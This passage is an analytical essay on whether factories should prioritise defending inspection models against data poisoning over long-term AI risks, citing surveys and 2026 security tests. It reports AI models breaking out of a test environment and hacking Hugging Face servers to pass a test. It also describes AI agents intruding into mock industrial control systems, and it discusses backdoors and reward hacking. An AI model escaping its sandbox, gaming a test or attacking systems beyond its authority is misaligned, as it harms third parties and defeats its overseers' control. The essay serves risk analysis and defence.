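Industrial firms probably do put these attacks ahead of long-term AI risks, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The practitioner surveys didn't compare poisoning with loss of human control, though they show that firms can name a threat without acting on it. Of the 25 organisations that told Kumar and colleagues whether they secured their machine-learning systems, only three said yes.

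An April 2026 survey comes a little closer to a comparison. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the research company Market Connections asked 105 US federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers what worried them about deploying AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, they most often mentioned protecting sensitive data, then preventing unauthorised actions, then guarding against adversarial manipulation and prompt injection. The second answer covers both kinds of worry, because an agent might take an unauthorised action either because an attacker tricked it or because it pursued its task in a way nobody intended. Plant managers may think differently from these federal officials.

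The ranking is therefore largely inferred from firms' budgets and duties. A factory has a security team but no department for long-term AI risks. But a household that buys a smoke alarm and no fallout shelter may still consider nuclear war the greater danger, and think that preventing it is the government's job. Similarly, we can't tell from a firm's budget whether its managers dismiss long-term risks, leave them to others or have never thought about them.

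### What a factory can change

Suppose the soother factory has €10,000 to spend. The managers think there is a 1% chance each year that a poisoned inspection network will cost the firm €5 million in recalls, and that better checks on the labelling contractor would halve that chance. The checks would save 0.5% of €5 million, or €25,000 a year on average.

Suppose the managers also think there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would destroy the firm, which is worth €500 million. The expected loss is €500,000 a year, ten times the expected loss from poisoning. But if spending €10,000 from one factory lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten billion, it reduces the firm's expected loss by five cents.

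These numbers are all invented, but they show that managers can sensibly spend on poisoning first even if they believe long-term risks are much larger. The right choice depends on how much their money reduces the expected loss, and the factory can check its contractor's work this week.

Experts also tend to think that someone other than industrial firms should deal with the larger risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks and say who was responsible for them. The experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility here included both the ability and the duty to address a risk.

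Factory managers have some influence over the AI systems they install. They can decide whether an agent may alter a pump's settings, even though they can't change how a laboratory trains the language model it is built on. But they control less of their own training pipeline than they may assume, particularly if they fine-tune a downloaded model.

Work on poisoning also appeals to the factory because it can test whether its spending worked. It can slip 100 marked photographs of cracked cherries into a batch and count how many its checks catch. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a donation to safety research made a catastrophe less likely. This is a real advantage, but a good score against known attacks can be misleading, as the tailored attacks on data filters showed. A manager who funds only what is easy to measure may also neglect a more serious risk.

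Much of the defensive work falls to people the factory already employs. The team that controls access to the office network can also restrict who edits the historian, the database that stores the plant's sensor readings, although someone has to assign it that task. The law now names these attacks, which gives firms another reason to act. But a legal duty reflects what regulators expect of a firm, and doesn't show that these attacks are a greater danger than long-term AI risks.

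### The attackers exist, but they mostly do something else

People who put these attacks first often argue that the attackers already exist, whereas AI systems that might escape human control do not. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months in 2026, causing flooding and loss of pressure. It also reports an attack that knocked a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, and the article doesn't mention poisoned models.

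Some intruders use AI as a tool for breaking in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey region of Mexico. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the network and write tools, and Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a promising target. Dragos, the security firm that analysed the attack, found no new industrial attack technique and no evidence that the intruders had compromised the operational systems.

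Booz Allen's tests in a mock plant, published on 6 October 2026, suggest that such an attack might go further. The company connected hundreds of devices in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, including real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robot arm. It gave AI models eight objectives, and they achieved all of them. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, gained administrative control and moved it.

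The models could also recover from mistakes. One edited the wrong version of the operators' display, found that nothing had changed, located the right version and took over the control room screens. It also found that a single gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices.

Conventional defences such as firewalls, network zones and software protecting individual computers slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often then tried another method or route. In one run, a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely.

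These results need independent replication. Booz Allen designed the plant and chose the objectives, and it calls its findings preliminary. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that Booz Allen used two models it declined to name, and that people had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. In a real plant, the outcome would depend on the equipment, the mechanical safeguards and the attacker's initial access.

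One model discussed making the operators' screens show false process readings. *The Factory Is Still Running*, Eurasia Review's commentary on the tests, points out that the model had only inferred this capability. The tests did not show a real operator being deceived.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen: Frontier AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a product, launched alongside another of the company's reports on AI attackers, that diverts attacking AI agents from real systems to decoys. A customer should want to see someone else repeat the tests, though the commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong.

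Other tests show a gap between planning an attack and carrying one out. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt an exploit from one PLC model to another and accidentally destroyed the hardware. They still had to give Claude significant guidance, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026).

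The most important detail of the Booz Allen tests for a factory may be that the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. An attacker who can move a robot arm with a default password has little reason to spend months poisoning the model that controls it. The soother factory should therefore change its default passwords before it buys a backdoor scanner.

These developments may still make poisoning easier. The attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' paper needed a simulator, a copy of the detector and a good understanding of the plant. An AI model that can explore a network and troubleshoot its own mistakes might supply some of that expertise, but neither the Booz Allen tests nor the Monterrey intrusion demonstrated this.

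### Near-term in what sense?

Nobody has confirmed a case of a poisoned model in an industrial plant, so "near-term" describes what attackers could do now better than what they are doing. A sceptical manager might therefore reasonably ask why a factory should prepare for such an attack.

One answer is that waiting for known cases is a bad policy when successful attacks may go unnoticed. Researchers have shown that the methods work, potential attackers have other ways to profit from harming plants, and several of the defences are cheap. Checking a contractor's labels also catches honest mistakes, so the factory benefits from the spending even if no one attacks it.

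This is a good answer, but a firm that accepts it can't then dismiss long-term risks just because they haven't happened yet. People who worry about loss of control also argue against waiting for a confirmed case, because the first serious one might be irreversible. The firm does have another reason to treat the two differently, which is that it can do more about its own training data than about a laboratory's next model.

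### Is "speculative" still a fair description?

The criticism that long-term AI risks are speculative, which has often been made, became harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company during a security test. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) explains that two models exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. They then hacked servers at the model hub Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion.

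People worried about loss of control can fairly claim to have predicted this kind of behaviour from AI models. A system with an ordinary goal, such as doing well on a test, harmed an outsider because that helped it reach the goal. This didn't require a criminal to direct it or anyone to give it a goal of causing harm. The episode ended well because the models were not capable enough to avoid detection, but future models may be.

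A security engineer could reply that this was a familiar kind of failure. OpenAI gave its models a hacking task in an environment with a security hole. Conventional penetration-testing tools can also hit the wrong target on a badly configured network. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion, and the two companies began fixing the flaws. On this view, the lesson is to build better isolation and monitor it, which is standard security work and doesn't require a theory about machines escaping human control.

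The reply explains how the models got out better than it explains what they did next. A conventional tool that strays outside its target is still doing what its programmer wrote, whereas these models found a route their developers had not intended. But the reply is right that people regained control by ordinary means. The incident shows that a model can act far outside its authority, but not that people could permanently lose control of one.

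A later test suggests the relevant abilities are improving quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

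The test conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. People also gave the models their goal, so the test measured capability, not whether a model would choose to attack. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

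The "long-term" label for AI risks is also becoming doubtful. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities in the five years from late 2025 at 21.5% if nobody took extra precautions. Such harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Many industrial controllers now in service will still be running in 2030, when that period ends.

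That percentage may be too high. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming practical precautions. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 71%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high, but the experts may have found it hard to give any risk a very low probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

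How much any of this matters to a factory depends on the AI it uses. The soother inspection network can only classify soothers as "good" or "defective", so it can't break into anything. An agent that can read maintenance reports, write code and change machine settings could cause trouble even without an attacker. *The Factory Is Still Running* cites a European Commission assessment from October 2026, which found that deeper use of AI in manufacturing was still limited. Most factories may therefore have time to decide what their agents are allowed to do before they depend on them.

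### One problem or two?

Firms may not have to choose entirely between addressing near-term attacks and long-term risks, because some of the same research applies to both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats reward hacking and failures under unfamiliar conditions as practical problems in existing machine learning that could become more serious as systems gain autonomy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes resistance to attacks, the detection of hidden behaviour and the control of a model's goals in one research programme.

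A firm that pays for research on backdoors could also be helping to address long-term AI risks. Like a backdoored model, a future model with an aim its developers didn't intend might behave well in tests but differently in use. A method for finding backdoors by examining a model's weights might also be able to find such an aim.

However, most of the defenses a plant can use against poisoning don't address a model's aims. For example, signing sensor readings and using medians wouldn't have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face. The two problems share some fundamental research, but plant engineers and laboratory researchers will spend most of their time on different work.

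Defenses against these attacks and against long-term AI risks overlap mainly in measures that limit damage whatever its cause. A fixed alarm that an AI agent can't switch off works whether somebody poisoned the agent, hid instructions in a document or gave it a badly chosen goal. The same is true of strict limits on what an agent may change, and of the ability to run the plant by hand, which CISA already recommends. A firm can justify these measures on security grounds alone.

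*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a different case against the division. It argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a general AI system with the wrong goals. If so, reducing present harms would also reduce long-term risk. This argument fits harms that spread through a whole society better than it fits a few cracked soothers, though repeated attacks on power or water supplies might qualify. The paper is presented as a first step and leaves the size of the effect to later work.

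### What is good for the firm and what is good for everyone

The soother factory valued a one-in-ten-billion reduction in the chance of catastrophe at five cents because it counted only the €500 million it would lose itself. If a catastrophe would cost the world €1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of global output, the same reduction would be worth €100,000 to the world. That is four times what the factory would save by checking its contractor's labels.

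So the factory could be right about its own interests and still make the worse choice for society. But that depends on how much its money would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If €10,000 reduced the chance by only one in a hundred billion, the benefit to the world would be €10,000, and checking the labels would be the better use of the money. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about what a firm should do if they differ on how much its money would help.

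Saeri and colleagues describe a version of this problem for AI risks in general. Their experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and the developers and governing bodies they held most responsible less exposed. Those with the most power to reduce a risk may then have too little reason to do so. The experts also rated competition between developers among the most severe risks, which makes it harder to assume that laboratories will deal with the problem if everyone else leaves it to them.

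A manufacturer might do more to correct those incentives through a trade association that asks for independent tests of the models its members buy, or supports laws that require such tests. This would cost each member very little, and members would benefit directly from knowing how an agent behaves before they connect it to a plant. A manufacturer can't correct the incentives by moving money from its security team to a research institute.

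Firms can also give too little weight to near-term attacks when the harm falls on other people. If an inspection network trained on poisoned data passes a cracked cherry, a baby may choke, and the firm may never pay the full cost of the harm. This gap between private and public losses is a reason to spend more on reducing both near-term and long-term risks.

### Does attention to one crowd out the other?

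Much of the public argument assumes that dramatic predictions about AI take attention and money away from harms that are already happening. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In one version, the talk does this by increasing hype and investment in AI. Each step of that argument could be wrong, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction.

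Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, some read about its immediate harms, some read about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

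Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result suggesting that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

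This is decent evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. It is weak evidence about firms, because people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a firm can't spend the same €10,000 on both. Also, the immediate harms in the study were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not attacks on industrial models. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

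For an industrial firm, the more relevant question is whether focusing on attacks makes it less willing to support work on long-term risks. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the reverse, whether attention to long-term risks reduces concern about near-term ones. In practice, focusing on attacks may take little away from long-term research, because few factories would have funded it anyway. Within a security team, a week spent on poisoned data is more likely to take time from fixing default passwords and unpatched controllers.
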